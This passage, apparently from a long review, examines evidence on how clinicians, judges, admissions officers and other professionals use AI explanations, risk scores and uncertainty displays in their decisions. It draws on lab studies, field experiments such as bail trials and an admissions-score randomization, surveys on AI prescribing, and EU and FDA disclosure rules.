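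Results from clinicians are just as mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found 13 studies that measured the effect of explanations on performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. In two studies, explanations of incorrect advice reduced clinicians' trust in the AI, as useful explanations should. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024) also provides evidence that explanations can help. Counting positive and negative results has limited value, however, because a small study can miss a real effect.

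### When explanations help

Some of the differences between studies may come from verifiability, meaning whether an explanation lets the user check that the output is correct. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) argues that explanations rarely help people and AI together do better than either alone. According to *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, the benefit of explanations depends largely on verifiability.

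For an explanation to help, checking the AI's advice has to take less effort than doing the task again. A heat map over the left lung shows a doctor where to look, but the doctor still has to read the X-ray to decide whether there is pneumonia. By contrast, if a sepsis alert lists the doctor's own antibiotic order as its main reason, the doctor can see at once that the alert adds nothing. Written reasoning can also make checking easier when it names a specific finding, because the radiologist can look for that finding on the scan.

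*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. In several studies, explanations that showed similar past cases or named clinical features improved both clinicians' opinions and their decisions. Feature attributions, including heat maps, more often improved only opinions. This pattern fits the verifiability argument, since a doctor can compare a past case or a named feature with the patient's image. But Ud Din and colleagues call the evidence fragile, and they rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians at high risk of bias.

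Experiments that include only correct advice cannot test whether people use explanations to check the AI's advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, explanations improved accuracy, but the AI's advice was always right, so explanations that merely persuaded people to follow it would have produced the same result. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of people without medical training reading radiology reports, provides better evidence. On some tasks where both the person and the AI were wrong, people switched to the right answer after seeing the explanation of the AI's prediction.

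Explanations can also help experts decide which cases to leave to the AI. *Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments in which experts were paid to make predictions and could delegate any case to an AI. Some experts first received an explanation of how the AI made predictions in general. These experts became better at judging their own ability and delegated more often and more effectively. Delegating means experts don't have to check each prediction, but it depends on the AI being reliable on the cases they hand over.

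### What vignettes leave out

Spitzer and colleagues set no time limit. The written reasoning averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the bare diagnosis, and a radiologist with a long queue of scans might not read it. When they adjusted for decision time and text length, the gain over working alone fell from 12.2 to 4.6 points. Time pressure might therefore remove some of the benefit, and might also make doctors more likely to accept a wrong diagnosis without checking.

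Spitzer and colleagues also counted every wrong diagnosis equally, without assessing how much harm each would have caused. Doctors who are answerable for a patient may check more carefully than they would in a study, or they may follow the AI because ignoring it would be hard to justify.

Clinicians on a ward can examine the patient again, order a test or ask a colleague. The neurosurgeons in Jin and colleagues' study had only the scans, although surgeons normally also consider symptoms and the patient's characteristics. This extra information could help a doctor catch an AI error that no explanation reveals. An experiment that leaves it out may therefore understate how well doctors catch errors without an explanation and overstate how much an explanation adds.

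Like the laboratory experiments, vignette studies usually include far more AI errors than a hospital would accept. Jabbour and colleagues' figures allow a rough correction. If the biased model had produced 10% of the predictions, and clinicians had responded to each kind of prediction as they did in the study, the AI would have raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points without heat maps and 3.1 points with them. The AI would lower accuracy overall once biased predictions exceeded about 20% of all predictions without heat maps, or about 33% with them, though this difference could be due to chance. Clinicians who rarely saw errors might also become less watchful, in which case each biased prediction would do more harm than it did in the study.

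## Field experiments: whether arbitrary differences between models reach the final decision

Retraining experiments show that an equally accurate model might have given the same person a different score. The difference matters to that person only if it changes what the doctor, judge or admissions officer decides. In the vignette studies, clinicians often followed wrong advice, but no patient's treatment depended on their answers. Field studies examine real decisions.

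### One applicant, two scores

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* describes an experiment at a highly selective US university during its 2021–22 admissions cycle. Applications were rising, and the university's old scoring tool had become ineffective because it relied on test scores that applicants no longer had to submit. The researchers built a replacement that learned from past admissions decisions to predict each applicant's chance of admission. Officers saw the prediction as a decile score from 1 to 10. They could use it to decide which applications to read first or to recheck ones they might have overlooked, but it did not automatically admit or reject anyone.

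The researchers trained two models on the same kinds of information, one using the previous year's applications and the other using the previous two years'. On held-out applications from the previous year, their AUROCs were 0.87 and 0.88. The models had the same average score but gave different deciles to 73% of the 19,545 applicants. The researchers randomly chose which model's score officers would see for each applicant, and officers did not know which model it came from.

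Showing officers a score that the researchers knew to be too low would be unethical, but this design avoids the problem because the university could reasonably have used either model. The two-year model did slightly better on past data, but its older records might have suited the new cycle less well. An ethics board approved the study. The researchers acknowledge that the design still affected applicants whose displayed score was the lower of the two. Any university that uses a single model also shows officers a lower score for some applicants than another reasonable model would give, without knowing which applicants they are.

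The researchers call the quantity they measured *algorithmic sensitivity*:

*algorithmic sensitivity = average of (Y with the more favourable score − Y with the less favourable score)*

Y is 1 if the university admits the applicant and 0 if not. If the university would admit 40% of a group when officers saw the higher scores and 30% when they saw the lower ones, the sensitivity is 10 percentage points. This definition does not require knowing which applicants deserved a place.

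Nobody can observe both outcomes for one applicant, so the researchers compared groups:

1. They kept the 14,305 applicants to whom the models gave different scores.
2. They split them by which model gave the higher score. Within each group, choosing a model at random also meant choosing at random between the higher and the lower score.
3. They compared admission rates within each group, then averaged the two differences, weighted by group size.

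| Model that gave the higher score | Admitted, lower score shown | Admitted, higher score shown | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year model | 4.2% | 4.5% | +0.3 (−0.7 to 1.2) |
| Two-year model | 3.7% | 4.3% | +0.6 (−0.3 to 1.5) |
| Both groups | 4.0% | 4.4% | +0.4 (−0.2 to 1.1) |

The interval rules out an effect much above one percentage point, and the researchers conclude that admissions decisions hardly depended on which score officers saw. But the university admitted only about 4% of these applicants, so an effect of 1.1 points would raise an applicant's chances by more than a quarter. The choice of score therefore did not decide most cases, but it could still have changed a few.

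### When the two models disagreed strongly

If officers relied on the score, a bigger gap between the two scores should have a bigger effect. The study's breakdown by size of gap seems to contain an error. For applicants whom the one-year model scored higher, the signs of the estimates are the reverse of what the admission rates beside them imply, and the estimates add up to the overall result only if their signs are flipped. The table below is calculated from the admission rates and combines both groups, leaving out 55 applicants with gaps of more than six deciles.

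| Gap between the scores | Applicants | Admitted, lower score shown | Admitted, higher score shown | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 decile | 6,375 | 5.1% | 4.6% | −0.5 (−1.6 to 0.5) |
| 2 | 3,880 | 3.7% | 4.9% | +1.2 (0.0 to 2.5) |
| 3 | 2,213 | 1.6% | 4.0% | +2.4 (1.0 to 3.8) |
| 4 | 1,156 | 3.3% | 3.7% | +0.4 (−1.7 to 2.5) |
| 5 | 462 | 4.7% | 0.4% | −4.3 (−7.2 to −1.4) |
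| 6 | 164 | 1.2% | 2.4% | +1.2 (−2.9 to 5.3) |

The effect does not grow steadily with the gap, which agrees with the researchers' conclusion. But with the signs corrected, at a gap of three deciles the applicants shown with the higher score did better in both groups, and the university admitted more than twice as many of them as of those shown with the lower score. Chance alone would seldom produce this result, or the result at a gap of five deciles, where the higher score seems to have hurt applicants. The five-decile result rests on only 12 admissions, though, and it is hard to see why officers would penalize a high score. Combining all gaps of three to six deciles gives an effect of +1.0 points, with an interval from −0.1 to 2.0. A moderate effect on the applicants about whom the models disagreed most therefore remains possible.

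Most of these applicants had little chance of admission whichever score officers saw, which could hide an effect. So the researchers looked separately at 3,561 applicants whose scores from the two models differed and included at least one 9 or 10. The same recalculation gives +0.5 points (−1.4 to 2.4), on an admission rate of about 9%.

### Why the score might have mattered so little

There are at least three possible explanations. Officers may have mostly ignored the score. They may have used it but corrected for it, knowing that a difference of a decile or two means little and that essays and recommendation letters contain information the model was not given. Or the university's procedure may have limited the score's influence, since the score was coarse, came without a recommendation and triggered no automatic action.

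The researchers say that their design cannot distinguish between officers who ignored the score and officers who discounted small differences. They still treat the score as an influence on decisions, because admission rates rose steadily with the score officers saw. This is weak evidence, because the models learned to imitate the university's past decisions, so their scores would match new decisions even if no officer looked at them.

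The explanations have different consequences. If officers ignore the score, its arbitrary variation doesn't affect their decisions, but the university gains nothing from the score. If they use the score and correct for that variation, they could benefit from its information while keeping the variation out of their decisions. If the procedure keeps the variation out, a university that started rejecting everyone below a certain decile could lose that protection immediately.

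Further experiments could distinguish these possibilities. A third group of applications with no score would show whether the score had any influence. Officers could also rate an application before and after seeing the score, which would show how much they change their rating and whether they change it less when the score conflicts with the file. To test the procedure, the university could have officers judge past applications again, with a consequence attached to the score for a random half, such as a second reading for everyone above 7. Using past applications would put no current applicant at risk.

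Four studies of other real decisions provide indirect evidence. Only one of them was a randomized trial.

| Setting | Design | What differed between cases |
|---|---|---|
| Bail, Dane County, Wisconsin | Randomized trial | Whether the judge saw a risk score and recommendation |
| Child-welfare calls, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | Observational, after a software fault | Whether the displayed score was right |
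| Sentencing, Virginia | Observational, around a cutoff | Which recommendation came with the score |
| Bail, Kentucky | Observational, around a change in the law | Whether a recommendation came with the risk level |

### A bail trial with and without the score

The Public Safety Assessment is a set of scores, based on age and criminal history, that estimate whether an arrested person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A fixed formula combines the scores with other considerations to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, a promise to return to court that requires no payment.

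*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) reports preliminary results from a trial in Dane County. A clerk numbered cases as they arrived, and staff gave the judge the algorithm's scores and recommendation only for even-numbered cases. The analysis covers 1,891 cases from the first year. The judge chose a signature bond in 705 of 943 cases without the scores (74.8%) and 705 of 948 with them (74.4%). The difference is 0.4 percentage points, with an interval of about 4 points either way.

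Seeing the recommendation changed some individual decisions, although the totals barely changed. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared each decision in the trial with the recommendation, whether or not the judge had seen it. Decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 75.5% when the judge had, an increase of 5.6 points (interval 1.7 to 9.5). Some decisions became harsher and others more lenient, and these changes largely cancelled out in the totals.

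A different model's recommendation could have changed the judge's decision for some defendants. Seeing a recommendation for cash bail made the judge about 8 percentage points more likely to impose it, and seeing one for a signature bond made the judge about 3 points less likely to impose cash bail. If both effects applied to the same defendants, switching the recommendation would change roughly one decision in ten. This estimate is rough because the trial never showed the judge competing recommendations.

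Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked whether the score made decisions more accurate, which is hard to measure. The judge can err by giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, or by imposing cash bail on someone who would not have. Nobody can count the second kind of error, because nobody sees what a person on cash bail would have done with a signature bond. This is the *selective labels problem*. The solution is to rewrite the error rate:

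*error rate = A + (N − B)*

A is the share of all defendants who got a signature bond and offended, B is the share who got one and did not offend, and N is the unknown share who would not offend if given one. Because the trial allocated cases at random, N is the same with and without the score, so N cancels when we subtract one error rate from the other.

From Imai and colleagues' counts, A − B for new crimes is 22.4 − 52.4 = −30.0 without the score and 21.3 − 53.1 = −31.8 with it. The error rate was about 2 points lower with the score, but the interval runs from roughly 9 points lower to 6 points higher. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement either. They estimated that following the recommendations automatically would have produced more errors than the judge made, mostly through unnecessary cash bail. A large language model in place of the judge also did worse.

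### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studies what happened when a software fault produced wrong risk scores. Workers in Allegheny County answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect and decide whether to investigate. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20. The highest-risk cases were also flagged, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. For some time, the fault caused the software to read some facts about families as zero, so some displayed scores were too high or too low.

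The study covers 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced. The workers clearly used the tool. The share of calls they investigated rose from 58% to 71% among cases that deserved a flag, while the overall share stayed at about 45%.

Staff also departed from the score more often when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of all flagged cases, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. These decisions seem to have been right, because after investigating, the agency opened a case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

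The study is observational, so the families with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in other ways. De-Arteaga and colleagues also checked each score by recalculating it later. Some facts, such as who was suspected of the abuse, had changed since the call, so a few of the apparent errors may reflect information the software did not have at the time.

The workers could look up the records that the software had misread, so if a score ignored three earlier reports about a family, the worker could find those reports. An admissions officer cannot check the choice between two valid models this way, because neither model has made a mistake to look up. The officer can only compare the score with other evidence about the applicant. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that the workers had learned to judge calls before they had the tool, and that people hired later might be less able to override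 it.

### Cutoffs and recommendations

The admissions score triggered nothing, but other scores change the recommendation when they cross a cutoff. In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using a risk score to sentence nonviolent felony offenders. Defendants below a cutoff got a recommendation for an alternative to jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just below the cutoff with those just above it. The two groups are nearly identical, so any difference in their sentences probably comes from the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter.

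An arbitrary modelling choice, such as which year's records to train on, could move a defendant from one side of the cutoff to the other, which would change the expected sentence by about a quarter. Even so, judges diverted fewer than half of the defendants who were recommended for diversion on the basis of their scores.

Stevenson and Doleac also compared outcomes before and after the courts adopted the score, using defendants whom it did not cover as a control group. Sentences rose for high scorers and fell for low scorers, total incarceration of nonviolent offenders stayed the same, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. This was partly because judges were often lenient with young defendants, who tend to have high scores. The score raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, but would have raised it by 15 if judges had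 always followed the recommendations. The judges may not have misjudged the risk, since courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency.

In Kentucky, a recommendation can be studied separately from the score behind it, because from June 2011 a new law recommended no money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without changing the checklist that scored them. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the checklist, which gave a defendant up to 24 points, including seven for a new charge while another case was pending and one for having no verified means of support. Judges heard only whether the risk was low (0 to 5), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 or more).

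In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2025) estimates that the share of defendants with a recommendation who were released without money bail rose by 15 points, from 31%, compared with high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation. Near the cutoff, the gap between moderate-risk and high-risk defendants grew from 6.5 points before the law to 12.7 points afterwards, so Albright estimates the effect of the recommendation there at about 6 points. The law also made judges consider the risk level, which some had skipped before, so the recommendation probably accounts for most but not all of these increases.

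Albright's explanation is that a recommendation protects the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the recommendation can share the blame with the legislature. An admissions score with no recommendation attached does not protect an officer in this way. Bail judges also decided within minutes, over the phone, while admissions officers read whole files. All these differences are consistent with the view that procedure determines how much an arbitrary score matters, but because the settings differ in several ways at once, we cannot tell from the comparison which difference is responsible. A sepsis alert, which goes off when a score crosses a threshold, resembles the Kentucky rule more than it does the admissions score.

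### When judges use discretion unevenly

An earlier version of the Kentucky paper, Albright (2024), compares the law's effect on Black and white defendants. Release without money bail rose by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the law, Black and white defendants with the same risk score received similar treatment. Afterwards, white defendants with low or moderate scores were about 10 points more likely to avoid money bail than Black defendants with the same scores. The 2025 version drops the section on race.

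Most of the racial gap came from differences between judges. When Albright allowed each judge to respond to the law differently, it shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Judges who saw more Black defendants tended to follow the recommendation less. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants were Black, while in a handful the share was above 30%, so differences between counties produced a racial gap across the state.

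Discretion can also reduce disparities. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites Cheng and colleagues' study of the Allegheny County tool, in which workers' judgement narrowed the gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children from 20% under the algorithm alone to 9%. In Kentucky, by contrast, defendants with the same score got the same recommendation, but whether they were released without money bail depended partly on the county where police arrested them.

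## Surveys: what professionals say they want to be told

Field studies record only what judges and admissions officers did with a score. Surveys and interviews can show what they would have liked to know about it, and can cover situations that barely exist yet, such as an AI that prescribes drugs without a doctor's approval. Their main weakness is that respondents face no consequences for their answers, so they may not act as they say they would.

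### Clinicians on an AI that prescribes by itself

A bill in the US Congress would let an AI system qualify as a prescriber, and Utah is running a pilot in which an AI renews prescriptions for 192 drugs. In *The Clinician's Veto*, LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 136 US clinicians with prescribing authority, using a short online questionnaire sent to email lists at several institutions. Three-quarters of the respondents were physicians, and most of the rest were nurse practitioners. Most respondents came from a single university hospital system. Clinicians who dislike the idea of AI prescribing may also have been more likely to reply, and the researchers think this made their results somewhat too negative.

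Few respondents wanted an AI to prescribe without a clinician's sign-off. Support was 5% or less for new prescriptions and for refills of high-risk drugs. Support was higher for refills of low-risk drugs, at 23.5% if the patient was not medically complex and 14% if the patient was.

The researchers then described two cases in which an AI has low confidence and passes the prescription to a clinician. In one, several drugs are defensible and the evidence does not clearly favour any of them, which is aleatoric uncertainty. In the other, the AI's training data contain few patients like this one, which is epistemic uncertainty. The questionnaire described both cases in plain language, without using either term. Clinicians chose what the screen should show them in each case.

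| What the screen should show | Evidence favours no single drug | Patient unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| A summary of the competing drugs, with the AI's confidence in each | 71.0% | 36.9% |
| Only the patient's clinical data (the AI abstains) | 15.3% | 46.9% |
| Something else, or unsure | 13.7% | 16.2% |

Each clinician answered for both cases, so the shift is not due to differences between groups of people. However, the question just before these asked whether the two cases were meaningfully different situations that should change their approach to the review, and that wording may have encouraged them to give different answers. About 60% replied that the cases needed a fundamentally different approach, 10% saw only minor differences, and 23% would have treated them alike.

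For the unfamiliar patient, neither option got a majority, and some clinicians wrote that they would like both. If a hospital hid the AI's suggestions in such cases, it would disappoint more than a third of these clinicians.

The vignettes also gave the reason for the AI's uncertainty as a fact. Real software has to estimate the reason, and in benchmark tests its estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty were often inaccurate. If it misclassified an unfamiliar patient as an ordinary close call, it would list competing drugs for someone on whom the model has almost no relevant data. Clinicians might not question that list, because most would accept it in a true close call.

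### Escalation and responsibility

Two-thirds of the clinicians (67.4%) said they would not permit an AI to prescribe unless it had a "calibrated confidence-based escalation mechanism", which the questionnaire defined as one that halts the AI and sends the case to a clinician when its confidence falls below a set level. They might still not permit an AI that had one, since few supported prescribing without sign-off.

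Clinicians also compared two AIs that ask for help with doubtful cases, one calibrated and one uncalibrated, with an AI that never asks. On a scale from 1 (much less safe) to 5 (much safer), the calibrated AI averaged 3.71 and the uncalibrated one 2.06. On average, they thought an AI with unreliable confidence would be less safe than one that never asked for help. This is sensible, because staff may assume that the AI will flag its doubtful cases. But the definition did not explain what calibration adds, so some clinicians may simply have preferred the better-sounding label.

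Respondents disagreed on who should set the confidence level that triggers a review. Only 5.3% chose the AI company, while 59.5% chose regulators, independent clinical boards or panels of several interested parties.

The last questions concerned blame. In four vignettes, an AI with either low or high confidence prescribed a new drug, and the patient had a serious reaction. In half of the vignettes, the AI reported its confidence and consulted the clinician, who agreed with the prescription. In the other half, it did neither. Respondents rated the responsibility of the AI company, the regulator, the health system, the clinician and the patient from 0 to 5.

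On average, respondents held the three organisations more responsible than the two individuals in all four vignettes. Averaging the two individuals together makes the contrast look stronger, because patients got the lowest rating every time. LaRocco and colleagues also conclude that clinicians accept more responsibility when the AI communicates its uncertainty. The vignettes don't isolate that effect, because a clinician also approved the drug whenever the AI reported its confidence. Most people would blame a clinician who approved a prescription more than one who never saw it.

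A fairer comparison uses only the vignettes in which the clinician approved the drug. In these, respondents held the clinician 0.16 points more responsible when the AI had reported low confidence than when it had reported high. The difference is small and comes from an exploratory analysis. Respondents were also rating an imaginary colleague, which is different from accepting liability themselves. One commented that they would never want to use AI if clinicians bore any of the blame for its mistakes.

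### Data scientists with conflicting explanations

Model builders usually encounter uncertainty about explanations before doctors do. Krishna and colleagues, whose measurements of disagreement between explanation methods appear earlier, also interviewed 25 data scientists at three US technology and financial companies. Of these, 22 almost always ran several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

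Nearly all of the professionals (24) thought that the numbers from different explanation methods were not comparable, so they looked at the order and direction of the main reasons instead. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards refusing a loan in one explanation and against refusing it in another, and would trust the prediction only if the first explanation was right.

The researchers then showed 25 people, about half of them from universities, pairs of explanations for the same prediction about a defendant. When the explanations disagreed, participants said which they would rely on. They chose Kernel SHAP two-thirds of the time. When the choice was between a plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, everyone who made a choice picked SmoothGrad. Asked about their own work, 86% said they used rules of thumb or did not know how to settle such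 conflicts, but this figure is based on only 14 people's answers.

A newer survey suggests that the problem persists. For *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026), Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues asked 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used explanations. Most questions allowed several answers.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Chose the method because it was easy to use or well documented | 53% |
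| Chose it because it was popular | 47% |
| Chose it because rigorous research supported it | 29% |
| Checked explanations against expert knowledge | 44% |
| Did not check faithfulness, or assumed it | 24% |
| Did not know how to check the quality of explanations | 44% |
| Found explanations moderately or significantly helpful | 76% |

The paper argues that the field needs better foundations. The survey had 34 respondents, so each accounts for about 3 percentage points, and people who had found explanations useful may have been more likely to take part. Even so, it is striking that three-quarters found explanations helpful when nearly half could not tell whether an explanation was any good.

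Checking an explanation against expert knowledge tests only whether it is plausible. The heat maps of the biased pneumonia model would have failed such a check, although they were faithful to the model.

Experts may also choose whichever explanation agrees with what they already believe. *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025) describes a study in which educators saw three explanations of a model's predictions about students. For one course, 80% trusted SHAP most. For another, 82% trusted LIME most, and nobody chose SHAP. The educators disagreed about why students succeed or fail, and tended to trust the explanation that matched their own view. The groups were small, but the result suggests that offering a doctor several explanations could strengthen a mistaken first opinion.

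### Nurse schedulers: what they said and what they did

Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026) combined questionnaires and interviews with tasks in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, so the study shows both what people said and what they did. They developed a planning tool with help from an experienced scheduler, then tested it with 16 staff at a German hospital, 12 of them ward managers or their assistants.

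The tool forecast how much care patients would need and how many staff would be absent over the next 30 days. Participants used it with and without a shaded band around the forecast, and a note on the screen explained that a wider band meant more uncertainty. A third version also showed how accurate the previous month's forecasts had been. The first three rows of the table show F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and fall when people miss correct days or name wrong ones.

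| | Forecast only | With band | With band and past accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding days that needed a change of plan | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Finding days when care demand was least uncertain | – | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Finding days when absences were most uncertain | – | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Confidence in their decisions (1 to 7) | 5.00 | 3.94 | 4.44 |

Participants could read the forecast but not its uncertainty. Many looked for the highest or lowest point of the band instead of its width, even after reading the note. One asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another suggested planning for extra staff on days when absences were hard to predict.

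The band also significantly lowered people's confidence. Some loss of confidence is reasonable when a forecast is uncertain, but people who misread the band could not tell which days' forecasts to doubt. The researchers drew the bands by hand to suit the tasks and tested no other kind of display. A written warning on the few most uncertain days might have worked better.

In a second task, the tool suggested six changes to a shift plan, with or without a short reason such as "reduction of overstaffing". Eleven participants found the reasons useful, and five said the reasons made them more willing to act on the advice. On average, though, participants accepted 4.50 of the six suggestions with reasons and 4.44 without, and their confidence hardly changed.

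Eye-tracking glasses showed that, with reasons on the screen, participants spent a larger share of their time looking at the advice and a smaller share looking at the shift plan, where they could have checked that advice. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that the reasons reassured people and partly replaced their own checking. The study is too small to rule out a moderate effect on acceptance, and it did not measure whether participants accepted the right suggestions.

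### Stated preferences and behaviour

Clinicians told LaRocco and colleagues that the source of an AI's uncertainty matters, but lay participants in the house-price experiments by Holstein and colleagues hardly acted on it. Both results may be right, because clinicians can call a specialist about an unfamiliar patient, while the volunteers had no similar option. The clinicians were also choosing what a screen should show, whereas the volunteers were deciding how far to follow it. The clinicians read about both kinds of case side by side, in plain words, while each volunteer in the first house-price experiment saw only one of the two labels.

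Surveys cannot settle which difference matters, because they do not measure what people would do. A clinician who prefers that the AI abstain might welcome any suggestion late in a busy shift. People may also prefer a display that makes their decisions worse, or fail to notice that it does, as the radiologists' ratings of GPT-4's list of five diagnoses suggest.

Researchers could test the clinicians' preferences by randomly assigning clinicians to see either competing drugs or only the patient's data, then comparing their prescriptions. The patients would be unfamiliar to the clinicians, and in some cases every drug the AI suggests would be wrong.

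### What the rules require developers to disclose

The EU's AI Act requires developers to supply instructions with high-risk AI systems. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 13*, covers all four sources of uncertainty to some extent.

| Source | What the instructions must contain |
|---|---|
| Data | When appropriate, specifications for the input data and relevant information about the training, validation and testing data |
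| Model | The accuracy and robustness found in testing, known circumstances that could affect them and, when appropriate, performance for particular groups of people |
| Explanation | Where applicable, what the system can do to help explain its output |
| Human | The measures for human oversight, including technical help with interpreting the output |

These duties concern the system as a whole. Article 13 does not explicitly mention the uncertainty of a single prediction, whether a second run would give the same reasons, or how often the experts who labelled the data disagreed. A regulator could argue that some of this falls under the article's separate duty to provide, where applicable, the information users need to interpret the output.

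Developers also have more time to comply. An amendment moved the general start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and essential services, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. For AI built into products that EU safety legislation already regulates, the date is now 2 August 2028.

In 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on medical devices that use AI, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It recommends what developers should submit for review, including information on data management, validation and labelling, and evidence on whether a device benefits all relevant demographic groups similarly. The guidance is not binding, and in July 2026 the FDA still listed it as a draft not for implementation. The final version is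 on the agency's B-list of planned guidance, which covers lower-priority topics.

LaRocco and colleagues describe another FDA document, from January 2026, on software that supports clinical decisions. It clarifies which software counts as a medical device and brings autonomous agents under FDA regulation. LaRocco and colleagues object that the 2025 draft relies on average accuracy, results for subgroups and *model cards*, which are short summaries of how a developer built and tested a model. A doctor treating the feverish 70-year-old could learn from these how the software performed on past patients, but not how far to trust its 30% estimate for him.
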